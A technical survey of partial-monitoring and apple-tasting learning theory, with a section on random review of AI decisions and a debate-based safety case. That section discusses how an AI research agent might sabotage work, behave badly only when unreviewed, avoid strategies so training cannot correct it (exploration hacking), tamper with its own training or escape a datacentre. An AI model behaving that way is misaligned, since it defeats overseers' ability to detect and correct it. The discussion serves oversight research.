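Information-directed sampling relies on estimates from past rounds, which an opponent can make worthless by changing the outcomes. Earlier in 2019, Lattimore and Szepesvári had handled opponents by supposing that the opponent draws the whole sequence of outcomes from a distribution the learner knows. The learner can then compute how much each signal would reveal about which of the N actions is best, and this information totals at most ln N units. They proved that the worst regret in this setting equals the worst regret against an unknown sequence, but their theorem doesn't construct a learner.

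Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, supplied the missing algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Exponential weights proposes a probability q(a) for each action a.
2. The learner solves an optimization problem to find better probabilities p(a) and a loss estimator G, a table that converts each action and signal into numbers for all the actions.
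3. It draws an action with the probabilities p and sees the signal.
4. It divides the matching entries of G by the probability of the action it took, and updates the weights with the result.

The older forecaster fixed its estimator K in advance and obtained p by mixing q with uniform exploration. The new algorithm chooses both together, to minimize the largest value over all outcomes of

(loss of p − loss of q + bias of G)/η + (noise of the estimates)/η²

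The difference between the first two losses is the price of departing from the proposal. The bias is the amount by which the estimated loss differences can be wrong on average. It is zero for an estimator of the earlier kind, but the learner may accept a little bias if that reduces the noise. The noise is

Σ p(a) × Ψ(η × G(a)/p(a))

summed over the actions a, where G(a) contains the numbers for the signal that a would produce. Ψ(z) is the average of exp(−z) + z − 1 over the entries of z, weighted by q, and is about half the average square when the entries are small. The noise is large if the estimator relies on an action that the learner rarely takes.

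Suppose that in the audit game checking incurs a loss of 0.25, and exponential weights gives probabilities of 50% to releasing, 40% to withholding and 10% to checking. The learner can move 40 percentage points from each of releasing and withholding to checking. The expected loss then falls from 0.525 to 0.325 on a bad output and from 0.425 to 0.225 on a good one, and the learner sees the outcome in 90% of rounds instead of 10%. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that in this game their algorithm never gives positive probability to both releasing and withholding in the same round, whereas earlier algorithms for playing against an opponent did.

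If V is the largest value that the minimum can take for any proposal q, then

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT × V

This is the bound for ordinary exponential weights with V in place of 1/8. V is at most 1/2 with full feedback and N/2 with bandit feedback. In an easy game without degenerate actions or duplicates, it is at most 3N³s², where s is the largest number of different signals that one action can produce. With the best η, the bound for such games is

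expected regret ≤ 2s × N^(3/2) × √(3T ln N)

For the audit game, N is 3 and s is 2, so the bound is about 37,700 over a million rounds for any loss per check between 0 and 1/2, compared with 64,000 for the 2006 forecaster. In a bandit problem with 16 actions, the new algorithm's bound is about 9,400, roughly half of Exp3's original bound of 17,500.

The proof that V is small first considers a game in which the opponent announces the outcome frequencies before the learner chooses. The learner can then shift probability from neighbour to neighbour towards the best action without raising its expected loss, while still taking the actions along the way often enough to compare them all. A minimax theorem shows that the learner does equally well if it has to choose first.

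The bound grows as N^(3/2), so ten times as many actions raise it about 32-fold, not counting the logarithm. This may be too pessimistic, because the N^(3/2) factor falls to √N times the largest number of steps between two actions in the graph of neighbours, and the best lower bound that depends on N grows only as √N. For hard games, V rises as η falls, which leads to the usual T^(2/3) rate, with a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

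In a second version, the learner doesn't need to know V. It adds up the values of the optimization problems it has solved so far and lowers η as the sum grows. If the problems are easier than the worst case, η stays higher and the regret bound is lower.

The main drawback is the computation, because the learner has to solve a new convex optimization problem in every round. Standard software can do this for small games, but the problem becomes numerically unstable when η is small. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a more stable approximation, which was reasonably accurate on the audit game at η = 0.01. Their simulations used only this game, which has three actions, with 2,000 random outcomes. They compared the method with their own previous algorithm when the loss for checking was 0.3, and with the 2006 forecaster when it was 1. These simulations don't show how the method performs in the larger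 or adversarial games for which they designed it.

### Linear partial monitoring

Matrices become impractical when there are many actions. For 30 slot machines that each either pay or don't, the loss matrix needs over a billion columns, one for each combination of results. Kirschner and colleagues instead describe the game by a list of d unknown numbers. Each action's expected reward is a known weighted sum of these numbers, and its signal consists of other known weighted sums plus random noise. The 30 machines then need only 30 unknowns, each machine's chance of paying.

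Information-directed sampling works directly in this form. The learner must know the weights and limits on the size of the unknowns and the noise. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm's regret is of order √T in easy games and T^(2/3) in hard ones, in both cases multiplied by the number of unknowns that the signals depend on.

With N actions and d unknowns, the basic version takes on the order of N²d² steps per round, or 9 million for 100 actions and 30 unknowns. A faster version compares every action only with the one that currently looks best, which reduces this to about Nd², or 90,000. It also considers only mixtures of that action and one other. This restriction raises the ratio by at most a third, so the regret bound changes only by a constant factor.

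The learner can still waste checks on irrelevant facts, because the standard measure of information counts anything learned about the unknowns. Kirschner and colleagues propose counting only what helps distinguish between the actions that might still be best. A learner using this measure has the same guarantees up to constants.

### When every input is different

A spam filter should not treat all messages alike, so its performance should be compared with that of the best action for each message. Kirschner and colleagues extend their method to this case, but rewards and signals must still be linear in the unknowns. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its learner can use any prediction method, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees, to estimate the outcome probabilities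 for each input.

An opponent may choose the inputs, but the outcome must be random given the input. The learner's class of models must include one that gives the true probabilities of the outcomes, and the prediction method must keep its total error small over the sequence. The loss and signal matrices are the same for every input, and the game can't have degenerate or duplicate actions.

A general method from 2021 by Foster and colleagues already achieved the best rates in this setting, but it requires the solution of a minimax problem in each round that no one is known to be able to compute efficiently. Balagopalan and colleagues replace it with two short formulas. In an easy game, let g be the difference between an action's estimated loss and the lowest estimated loss. The learner takes each action other than the apparent best with probability

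1/(N + κg)

and gives the rest to the apparent best. The number κ grows as √T. For the audit game with a check price of 0.2 and κ = 100, the probabilities are:

| Estimated chance that the output is bad | Release | Check | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.4% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 86.1% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 1.9% |

Foster and Rakhlin had used this rule for bandits, where every action reveals its own loss. It also works here, which is surprising because withholding reveals nothing. The learner can compare withholding with releasing only through checks. When releasing looks best, a check has a lower estimated loss than withholding, so the rule automatically checks more often than it withholds. The drawback of this simplicity is that, in the first row, the learner withholds 1.1% of outputs that are almost certainly good and learns nothing from doing so.

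With M candidate models, the regret in easy games is of order sN × √(T ln M). For 16 models and a million rounds of the audit game, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants. In hard games, the learner picks an action uniformly at random in a small share of rounds and takes the apparent best action in the rest. Its regret is then of order T^(2/3). The share of random rounds is again fixed in advance and the same for every input, so the learner explores as much on obvious cases as on doubtful ones.

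Each decision takes one pass over the actions and one call to the prediction method. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, another version retrains its model only about log T times in T rounds, or about 20 times in a million rounds.

### Tests on language-model routing

Balagopalan and colleagues tested the rule for easy games on 12,648 yes/no reading questions. For each question, the system could use the answer of a weak language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, or ask a stronger one, Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose answer was counted as correct. Asking the stronger model added a loss of 1. Using the weak model's answer added no loss if it was correct and a loss between 1.8 and 3.3 if it was wrong, but the system could detect the error only by asking the stronger model. This is apple tasting with different losses. If the loss for an error is 2, asking the stronger model has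 the lower expected loss when the chance that the models disagree is above 50%.

The researchers ran each method on 20 random orderings of the questions. With a linear model of the disagreements, the new rule had a lower average total cost than CBPSide, an older method based on confidence intervals. CBPSide also used a linear model, which suggests that the exploration rule itself helped. With decision trees, the new rule also beat PG-TS, a Bayesian method for apple tasting, but that gain may come from the trees. A method that explored for a fixed period and then stopped learning remained competitive, despite its worse theoretical rate.

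A second test used 3,000 artificial items with ten features each, and a penalty per check of between 0.1 and 0.45. The new rule consistently did better than CBPSide and the method that stops learning. It did about as well as a randomized version of CBPSide, which needs more computation. The paper is inconsistent about the noise in these data. The main text describes a logistic model, which would make the answers random, but the appendix describes a fixed threshold with no noise.

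In both tests, the researchers chose each method's exploration setting by picking the one with the lowest cost on the same runs. A real service would have to choose the setting beforehand. Balagopalan and colleagues call the routing comparisons exploratory. Both games were easy ones, so neither test evaluated the rule for hard games. The routing test also assigned the same loss to every error of the weak model, although a wrong answer matters more for some questions than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues leave losses that depend on the input to future work.

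## Random review of AI decisions: the low-stakes argument (from 2021)

The routing test gave every wrong answer the same loss, and the bounds in earlier sections cap the loss of a decision at 1. In practice, an AI system's worst decision may do thousands of times as much harm as a typical error. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered what online learning can guarantee in situations he called low-stakes, where no small group of decisions matters much. He argued that in these situations it is enough to keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces, provided someone can judge those decisions correctly.

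### The bound and where it comes from

The definition uses two quantities, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can change the total utility. The second, k, is the delay before retraining takes a decision into account, counted in decisions. A situation is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the system's total utility over T decisions then falls short of an aligned system's by at most

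order ρ × k × √T

An aligned system here means one that is about as capable but decides as its overseers would want.

Suppose a company's AI system decides a million refund claims, the worst decision costs $100, and retraining is immediate, so k = 1. Ignoring constants, the bound is $100 × 1,000 = $100,000, or ten cents per claim. Over 100 million claims, the bound per claim falls to one cent. If a single decision could cost $10 million, the bound for a million claims would be $10 billion, which is too large to be useful to most companies.

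The proof must deal with the fact that decisions have later effects. Let U(t, y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes all later decisions. Suppose an aligned system would achieve 100 over three decisions. The actual first decision lowers this to 98, the second is fine, and the third lowers it to 95. The total shortfall is 5, which is the sum of the losses at each step, 2 + 0 + 3. The same holds for any number of decisions, because the value after one actual decision is also the value before the next if everything from then on is aligned. The shortfall is therefore the sum over all steps of

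U(t, aligned output) − U(t, actual output)

Each term is at most ρ. Ordinary regret doesn't account for how a different rule would have changed later inputs. Here U includes those effects, so the sum is the real difference in outcomes, but ρ must include them too. If a bad decision locks the company out of its own servers, everything it loses as a result counts towards ρ.

What remains is an online learning problem with these differences as losses. The system learns by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters a little after each decision, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Let η be the step size, D the distance from the starting parameters to good ones, and G the largest gradient. If the losses are convex, meaning that the loss surface is shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, the squared distance to the good parameters changes in each round by at most

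−2η × (regret in that round) + η²G²

The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

which is DG√T for the best η. The two terms play the same roles as in the bound for exponential weights. G grows in proportion to ρ, and D goes into the constant, which could be large for a model that has much to learn.

The factor k is larger than necessary. With a delay of 100 decisions, the formula gives $10 million for the refunds. But the company could run 100 separate learners and give each of them every hundredth claim. Each learner would decide 10,000 claims and get its feedback in time, for a regret of about $10,000, or about $1 million across all 100 learners. In general, this replaces k√T with √(kT).

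### Reviewing a random share

The argument so far relies on feedback for every decision, but human reviewers can't check a million claims. Christiano had already proposed a solution in essays on the website Arbital. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a reviewer labels a random subset of decisions after the system has made them, and the system trains on those. Since any decision may be chosen, the ones used for training can't differ noticeably from the rest.

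Suppose the reviewer picks each decision with probability p, and training divides each reviewed gradient by p, the usual importance weighting. The average squared gradient then rises from G² to at most G²/p, and the bound becomes

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/(2p)

or DG√(T/p) for the best η. Random review therefore multiplies the bound by 1/√p, just as it does for a finite set of rules, so reviewing 1% raises it tenfold. For the refunds, with k = 1:

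| Share reviewed | Bound on the shortfall | Average occurrences of a new failure until a reviewer sees one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | 1 |
| 10% | $316,000 | 10 |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | $3,160,000 | 1,000 |

Reviews can also be more useful if a model learns from them how to review. *Efficient feedback*, another of the Arbital essays, suggests training an evaluator to predict human ratings and training the main system on those predictions, while both keep learning. The evaluator can rate every decision, which removes the noise from sampling, but any systematic mistake it makes affects the main system's training. According to *human in the counterfactual loop*, a weak system may have to consult its overseer regularly, but many similar systems can share the data, so the overseer may have very little work to do for each one.

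### What the average hides

A bound of $1 million on the total loss over a million claims limits the average loss to $1 per claim, but it doesn't limit how unevenly the losses are spread. The system could lose $100 on each of 10,000 claims in a single afternoon and make perfect decisions for the rest of the year.

The last column of the table shows why failures may cluster. If the system starts to make a new kind of mistake and reviewers check 1% of its decisions, the mistake happens about 100 times on average before they catch one. In about one case out of 20, they review none of the first 300. The mistakes can continue even after one is caught, because the system makes k more decisions before retraining takes effect, and a single gradient step may not be enough to correct the problem.

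A hundred failures cost at most $10,000 for the refunds, but could cost $100 million for decisions that can each lose $1 million. A company that reviews 1% of decisions should therefore ask whether it could survive the worst failure happening 100 times.

### Paying to see a reward

A system might also decide when to ask for a review. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn from rewards but see a reward only if they request it, and each request subtracts a fixed amount from their total reward. When the agent chooses among several slot machines, the problem is a hard partial monitoring game, like label-efficient prediction, so the regret is of order T^(2/3).

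If the machines never change and the agent knows how many rounds remain, it should pay for observations first and then stop for good. Delaying an observation teaches it nothing and leaves fewer rounds in which to use what it learns. Deciding when to stop is difficult. One more observation rarely changes which machine looks best, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops too early. Krueger and colleagues' method estimates how many observations it would take to overturn the current favourite, and keeps paying while those observations would cost less than a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, it never quite beat the alternatives but was more reliable across different prices. Stopping for good is unsafe for a deployed system whose inputs change, which is one reason to prefer random reviews that never end.

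When actions also affect what situation comes next, observing some rewards is useless. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing that position's reward can't improve any decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to a type of planning that treats the agent's beliefs as part of the situation, so the agent can plan its requests for information along with its other actions.

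Often, though, the agent can't get a review just by asking for one. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback only when its owner is at home or a working sensor is nearby. If the robot spills water in an empty house, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. The robot must not treat a lack of feedback as approval, or learn to avoid the owner or break the sensors. In the paper's model, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the robot sees. The robot can influence the monitor, for example by moving to a room with a sensor, and has to take this into account when it plans.

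Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first bound for this model that holds after a finite number of steps. Let q be the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. The number of steps at which their agent does noticeably worse than the target policy grows as 1/q, and they show that this dependence essentially cannot be improved. This agrees with the factor of 1/√p above, because an average regret of order 1/√(pT) falls below ε once T exceeds about 1/(pε²). Reviewing a hundredth as often therefore takes a hundred times as long to reach the same accuracy.

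Some rewards may never be visible, so Kazemipour and colleagues' agent looks for them for a while and then assumes that any it has not seen are as bad as possible. In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure on a grid where some squares caused a large hidden loss, and it saw the other rewards only 5% of the time even with the monitor on. It learned to avoid the squares with hidden losses, while an older method kept visiting them. Across 48 test environments, it did better than the older method in 43 and about as well in the other five. All of these environments were small enough for the agent to count its visits to each situation. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) extends the approach to agents that generalize from monitored situations to unmonitored ones.

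### A safety case built on the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

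Human reviewers may not be able to judge such work, so the sketch relies on debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a model that simulates a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much from a different policy.
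2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat higher level ε, because training continues.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The bound ε′ comes from an imaginary debate that explores every argument and counterargument and calls a judge at the end of every branch. This full debate would take far too long, so a real debate follows a single branch, which the debaters choose because they expect to win there. For ε′ to be small, the full debate must usually reach the truth, the judges must not make systematic errors, and the single branch must give nearly the same result as the full debate. The last condition fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find.

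Online training enters in the third claim. The agent may behave differently once deployed, either because its tasks change or because it was only pretending during training. The sketch therefore puts every answer and action through a debate and retrains the models every k steps. Because debate covers every output and not a random sample, the factor 1/√p doesn't arise. But the judgments are imperfect, and Buhl and colleagues give the bound on the shortfall as

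order ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision doesn't shrink with longer training. In the refund example with ε′ = 0.1%, both terms are $100,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is $1 million and the second is $10 million. A learned evaluator that makes systematic mistakes would add a term of the same kind.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as a hostile system could make them. If the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and ε is 0.1%, about ten will be bad, so the argument works only if sabotage takes considerably more than ten. The resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. The final paper also has to pass several debates in a row. Repeating the debate helps against the judge's random errors, but an argument that exploits a consistent human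 bias would probably win every time.

Buhl and colleagues do not think the case is strong with current techniques. The largest gap they describe is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The regret bound does not protect against this, because gradient descent learns only from what the model tries.

### Objections and replies

The √T bound is proven only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano replied that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, that failure limits aligned and unaligned models alike. He said the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, and that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an argument that an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. This is a reasonable hope, but the bound is then only a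 heuristic for the systems people actually use. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with the bound.

Regret normally compares the learner with one fixed rule, but here the benchmark also changes over time, because the aligned system has to match a model that keeps improving. No learner can compete with a benchmark that may change arbitrarily in every round, since such a benchmark can always be right. Christiano suggested comparing the model with the best systematic modification of itself, for which similar bounds exist, or with a single aligned model as capable as the final one. The second comparison is more demanding, and he expected a bound for it to be harder to prove.

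Random review works only if the system can't predict which decisions will be reviewed. If reviewers work only on weekdays, a system could behave well from Monday to Friday and badly at weekends, and the reviews would find no problems. Drawing the sample at random after the decision fixes this. According to the Arbital essay, researchers would probably never need a cryptographic random number generator to do so. Importance weighting allows unequal review rates, so a company could review 20% of large refunds and 0.5% of small ones.

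Some readers of the version that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted on a forum doubted the assumptions about training. One argued that ruling out exploration hacking is nearly as hard as alignment itself, because a model may know something, such as a password, that trial and error would never bring out. Buhl and colleagues prefer this problem to detecting bad intentions because it is clearly defined as showing that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. They admit that nobody yet knows how to show this.

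The most serious doubt is whether important uses of AI are ever low-stakes. Another reader expected the agent to talk its way out of the datacentre, and thought that only a narrow range of systems would be capable enough to help but still containable. Marie_DB, one of the safety case's authors, agreed that the fourth claim is "the weakest part" and called it a stop-gap. She added that the agent might interfere with its own online training, which would remove any limit on k. But she expected a period in which other safeguards could contain such systems while debate caught the subtler sabotage.

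Many small decisions can together do great harm if reviewers don't understand them, even without a sudden disaster. The bound limits this harm only if the reviews are accurate, because errors that reviewers consistently approve count toward the term that grows with T. For single irreversible errors, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes one. In later work on asking for help, the check also comes before the decision.

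## Which rules can be learned from one-sided feedback (from 2023)

Random review works only if the reviewer can judge any decision. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank is like the apple taster, who gets feedback only on the items he accepts.

The early apple tasting bounds depend on M+ and M−, the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections that some standard learner makes under full feedback, so using them requires already having such a learner. The bounds don't show which property of a class of rules makes it hard to learn, and they assume that some rule in the class makes no mistakes. Raman and colleagues removed both limitations by basing their bounds on a measure of the class itself.

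### The Littlestone dimension

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score of 1, 2 or 3, and the perfect rule accepts everyone whose score reaches a cutoff of 1, 2, 3 or 4, where 4 means that nobody qualifies. The opponent first sends an applicant with a score of 2 and declares the bank's prediction wrong, whatever it is. If the right answer is therefore "good", the cutoff must be 1 or 2, and the opponent next sends an applicant with a score of 1. If it is "bad", the cutoff must be 3 or 4, and the opponent sends an applicant with a score of 3. In both cases, each answer for the second applicant fits one of the two remaining cutoffs, so the opponent can declare the second prediction wrong too.

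The opponent's plan forms a tree, with an item at each fork and a branch for each of the two answers. The plan works if every path fits at least one rule. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest such tree whose paths are all equally long. In the example, L is 2, because a tree with three levels would need eight rules, one for each path, and there are only four. Littlestone proved in 1987 that with full feedback and a perfect rule, the best deterministic learner makes exactly L errors in the worst case.

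With a million possible cutoffs, L is 19. If the cutoff can be any real number, the opponent can keep splitting the remaining interval forever, so L is infinite and every learner's worst-case errors grow in proportion to T, even with full feedback.

### Effective width

Under apple tasting feedback, two classes with the same L can behave very differently. For example, with infinitely many kinds of item, one class could contain the rules that label exactly one kind bad, and another the rules that label exactly one kind good. L is 1 for both because the first exceptional item identifies the rule.

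If only one kind is bad, the learner can accept everything until it gets a bad item, then reject that kind and make no more errors. A learner that starts by rejecting everything never finds out which kind is good when only one is. The earlier construction with 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 kinds applies to the class of rules with one good kind, so every learner averages at least 500 errors on some sequence of a million items.

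Raman and colleagues capture the difference with a lopsided tree. On any path, the opponent may answer "good" at most w times, and the path ends at the wth "good". He may answer "bad" as often as the tree's depth allows. The effective width W is the smallest w for which such trees cannot be arbitrarily deep.

If only one kind is good, the opponent can call any number of kinds bad before calling one good, so trees with w = 1 can have any depth. No rule allows two good kinds, which limits the depth for w = 2, so W is 2. If only one kind is bad, no rule fits two bad answers about different kinds, which limits the depth even for w = 1, so W is 1.

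To keep its false acceptances below some limit under full feedback, a learner must risk W − 1 false rejections. Each time the learner wrongly rejects, the opponent uses up one "good", and each time it wrongly accepts, he moves one level deeper in his tree without using one. His tree has no depth limit when he has only W − 1 uses of "good", so he can force either W − 1 false rejections or as many false acceptances as he wants.

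With w = W, the depth has some limit D, and Raman and colleagues give a learner that makes at most W − 1 false rejections and D false acceptances. When the surviving rules disagree, it accepts the item only if the answer "bad" would lower the depth limit for the rules that remain. A false acceptance therefore always lowers the limit by at least one. The random conversion from the original work then turns this into an apple tasting learner with

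expected errors ≤ D + 2√((W − 1)T)

When the number of rounds T is at least W − 1, no learner can guarantee fewer than √((W − 1)T)/8 errors on average. If up to 100 kinds may be good, W is 101, and the lowest average number of errors a learner can guarantee over a million rounds is between 1,250 and 20,100.

### Three rates

When some rule is perfect, expected errors can therefore grow in only three ways:

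| Effective width | Expected errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | exactly one kind is bad |
| finite, at least 2 | order √T | exactly one kind is good |
| infinite | order T | a cutoff that can be any real number |

The middle case doesn't exist under full feedback, where errors are either bounded or proportional to T. It arises because a learner that must risk even one false rejection has to explore by accepting some items that should probably be rejected, as in the original conversion. A class with W = 1 needs no such exploration, because the learner can accept every item that any surviving rule would accept.

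No class has a rate between √T and T, because W is never more than L + 1. If L is finite, the rate is √T or better, and if L is infinite, even full feedback wouldn't help.

Every finite class has W = 1 and therefore a constant error bound, but that constant can be very large. With a million possible cutoffs, the learner that accepts whenever any rule does can make 999,999 false acceptances. This happens when applicants arrive in increasing order of score and each false acceptance rules out one cutoff, until only the highest is left. Raman and colleagues' bound also holds for larger w, with the matching depth limit. Setting w = L + 1 gives a bound of L + 2√(LT), or about 8,700 errors in a million rounds. The constant bound is better only for sequences thousands of times longer.

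### When no rule is perfect

For noisy labels, Raman and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret lies between

√(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T)

so the Littlestone dimension alone determines the rate, apart from the logarithm. The lower bound holds even with full feedback. For L = 1 and a million rounds, the two figures are about 354 and 11,200.

Their learner uses exponential weights with importance weighting, and updates the weights only after it accepts an item. The probability of accepting is the share of the weight held by rules that would accept the item, adjusted so that it never falls below the learning rate η. Rare acceptances make the estimates noisy, but this does little harm, for the same reason as in the example of the police officer who nearly always stands in the same place. For N rules and T rounds, the regret is at most 3√(T ln N). With 16 rules and a million rounds, this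 bound is about 5,000, compared with 1,177 under full feedback.

An infinite class must first be reduced to a finite set of candidates. Littlestone's optimal learner makes at most L errors on the labels of any rule in the class, so over T rounds, every rule's answers equal that learner's predictions with at most L of them reversed. Simulating the learner once for each choice of rounds to reverse gives at most about T^L candidates. The logarithm of this number is L ln T, which is the source of the logarithm in the bound. The method is impractical because it needs so many simulations, up to about 10¹⁸ for L = 3 and a million rounds.

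Effective width still matters when the best rule makes few errors. Chase and Mehalel (2025) count the learner's total errors instead of its regret. If W is 1 and the best rule makes k errors, the learner's total is of order k, with a constant that depends on the class. A bank that must find the one bad kind of applicant can thus tolerate a few wrong labels without its total errors growing with T. For larger finite W, the total is of order k + √T, ignoring logarithms.

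### Learning without coin tosses

With full feedback and a perfect rule, randomness reduces the number of errors by at most a constant factor. Under apple tasting feedback, it was unclear whether a learner needed randomness. A deterministic learner never sees the correct labels of the items it rejects, and an opponent can compute in advance which items it will reject. Raman and colleagues had deterministic methods only for classes with W = 1 or L = 1, but conjectured that one exists whenever W is finite. Chase and Mehalel proved the conjecture.

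A deterministic guarantee is useful in practice because it holds in every run, not just on average, and it remains valid if the opponent reacts to the learner or could have predicted a randomized learner's random numbers.

The class with one good kind shows how such a learner can work. The learner counts how often it has rejected each kind, and accepts a kind once its count reaches 1,000. If that kind is the good one, the learner has made 1,000 false rejections. If it is bad, the learner makes one false acceptance and rules the kind out. Each false acceptance needs 1,000 earlier rejections, so there can be at most 1,000 false acceptances in a million rounds. The learner therefore makes at most about 2,000 errors in total.

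Chase and Mehalel extend this to any N rules. For each rule, the learner counts the rounds in which that rule would have accepted but the learner rejected. The learner doesn't know how many good items it has rejected. But it knows that if a particular rule is perfect, the number is exactly that rule's count. A rule with count d gets a weight of 2^(ηd), and the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up the weights of all surviving rules that would accept the item.
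2. If the sum is at least N, it accepts. If the item turns out to be bad, it discards all those rules.
3. If the sum is below N, it rejects and raises each of their counts by one.

Suppose there are 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, and a million rounds. The learning rate √(log₂ N / T) is then 0.0045. If the same group of rules keeps voting to accept, the learner gives in sooner when the group is larger:

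| Rules voting to accept | Rejections before the learner accepts |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Half | about 224 |
| One in 1,024 | about 2,240 |
| A single rule | about 4,470 |

Early on, a false acceptance is worth risking when it would eliminate half the rules. The last row also limits the number of false rejections, because the perfect rule's count can't exceed it.

Each false acceptance removes a total weight of at least N. Weight grows only when the learner rejects, and each rejection adds less than ηN because the rules that gain weight have a combined weight below N at that point. The weights start at N in total, so the learner can make at most ηT + 1 false acceptances, which is also about 4,470. Chase and Mehalel's proof gives a larger bound, 6ηT, but both are of order √(T log N).

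For an infinite class, the learner again simulates T^L candidates, and its errors are at most of order

√(LT log T)

Chase and Mehalel show that some classes force every deterministic learner to make this many errors. A randomized learner can keep its errors to order √(LT), which is lower by a factor of √(log T), or about 4.5 for a million rounds.

Randomizing saves much more if the best rule makes some errors. For classes with finite W of at least 2, again ignoring logarithms, a deterministic learner's errors are of order √(kT) + √T, while a randomized learner's are of order k + √T. With a million rounds and k = 100, these are 11,000 and 1,100. To force many errors on a deterministic learner, the opponent divides the sequence into 100 phases of 10,000 rounds, and in each phase a different rule is the only one that would accept. The opponent makes every item the learner accepts bad. If the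 learner will accept fewer than 100 times in some phase, the opponent can foresee this and make all the items it rejects there good. The learner is then wrong in all 10,000 rounds of that phase, while the phase's rule makes fewer than 100 errors. If the learner accepts at least 100 times in every phase, it makes at least 10,000 false acceptances in total.

### Letting the learner choose the order

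In the settings so far, the opponent decides which item comes next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner see all n items at the start and decide on them in any order. A company that has received all its job applications can choose whom to interview this way.

The order of applicants matters greatly for cutoffs. A bank that works down from the highest score can accept everyone until the first bad applicant, then reject everyone below. It makes at most one error, even if the cutoff can be any real number. An opponent who controls the order can force errors in proportion to n.

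For the class with one good kind, the order hardly helps. Suppose there are again 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 kinds. With probability about two thirds, the opponent picks one kind at random to be good; otherwise all are bad. A learner that rejects everything averages about 667 errors. A learner that tries one item of each kind until it finds a good one averages about the same, and Devale and colleagues prove that no strategy does better.

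Three numbers determine the rate when some rule is perfect. The VC dimension, a standard measure in learning theory, is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination. The star number is the size of the largest set of items for which one rule calls them all bad and, for each item, another rule calls only that one good. The self-directed dimension is the number of errors the opponent can force under full feedback when the learner chooses the order. There are four possible rates:

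| VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | infinite | infinite | order n |
| finite | infinite | finite or infinite | order √n, up to logarithms |
| finite | finite | infinite | unbounded, but at most order log n |
| finite | finite | finite | constant |

In the second row, the learner repeatedly drops rules that would accept very few of the remaining items. It then accepts the item that most of the other rules would accept, so every false acceptance eliminates a substantial share of them. When it has dropped every rule, it rejects the remaining items. If the VC dimension is 1, it makes at most about 7,400 errors on a million items.

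The method for the third row relies on the fact that if a finite family of sets contains the union of any two of its sets, some element lies in at least 38% of them. Devale and colleagues give the class this property by adding every rule of the form "accept if any of these rules would", which doesn't change the star number. There is then always an item that at least 38% of the surviving rules would accept, and each false acceptance eliminates those rules. With a star number of 2 and a million items, this limits the errors to about 72. The paper also constructs a class in this row whose errors grow at least as fast as log log n, but the exact rate is unknown.

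Devale and colleagues had expected three rates and spent a long time trying to prove a constant bound for every class with a finite star number. They report that the language model GPT 5.6 Pro pointed them to an older construction that led to a counterexample. Some of the upper bounds also came from language models.

With noisy labels, the regret is of order √(n × VC dimension), up to a factor of √(log n). The learner that achieves this takes the items in an arbitrary order. Its advantage over ordinary apple tasting comes entirely from seeing all the items beforehand, which reduces even an infinite class to a manageable number of labelings.

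### Random answers and a prior

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) assumes that labels come from a probability model instead of an opponent. In one example, a company monitors card payments and learns whether a payment is fraudulent only if it investigates. Each payment has d features, and the chance of fraud is a logistic function of their weighted sum, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum increases. The company doesn't know the weights but starts with a prior distribution over them.

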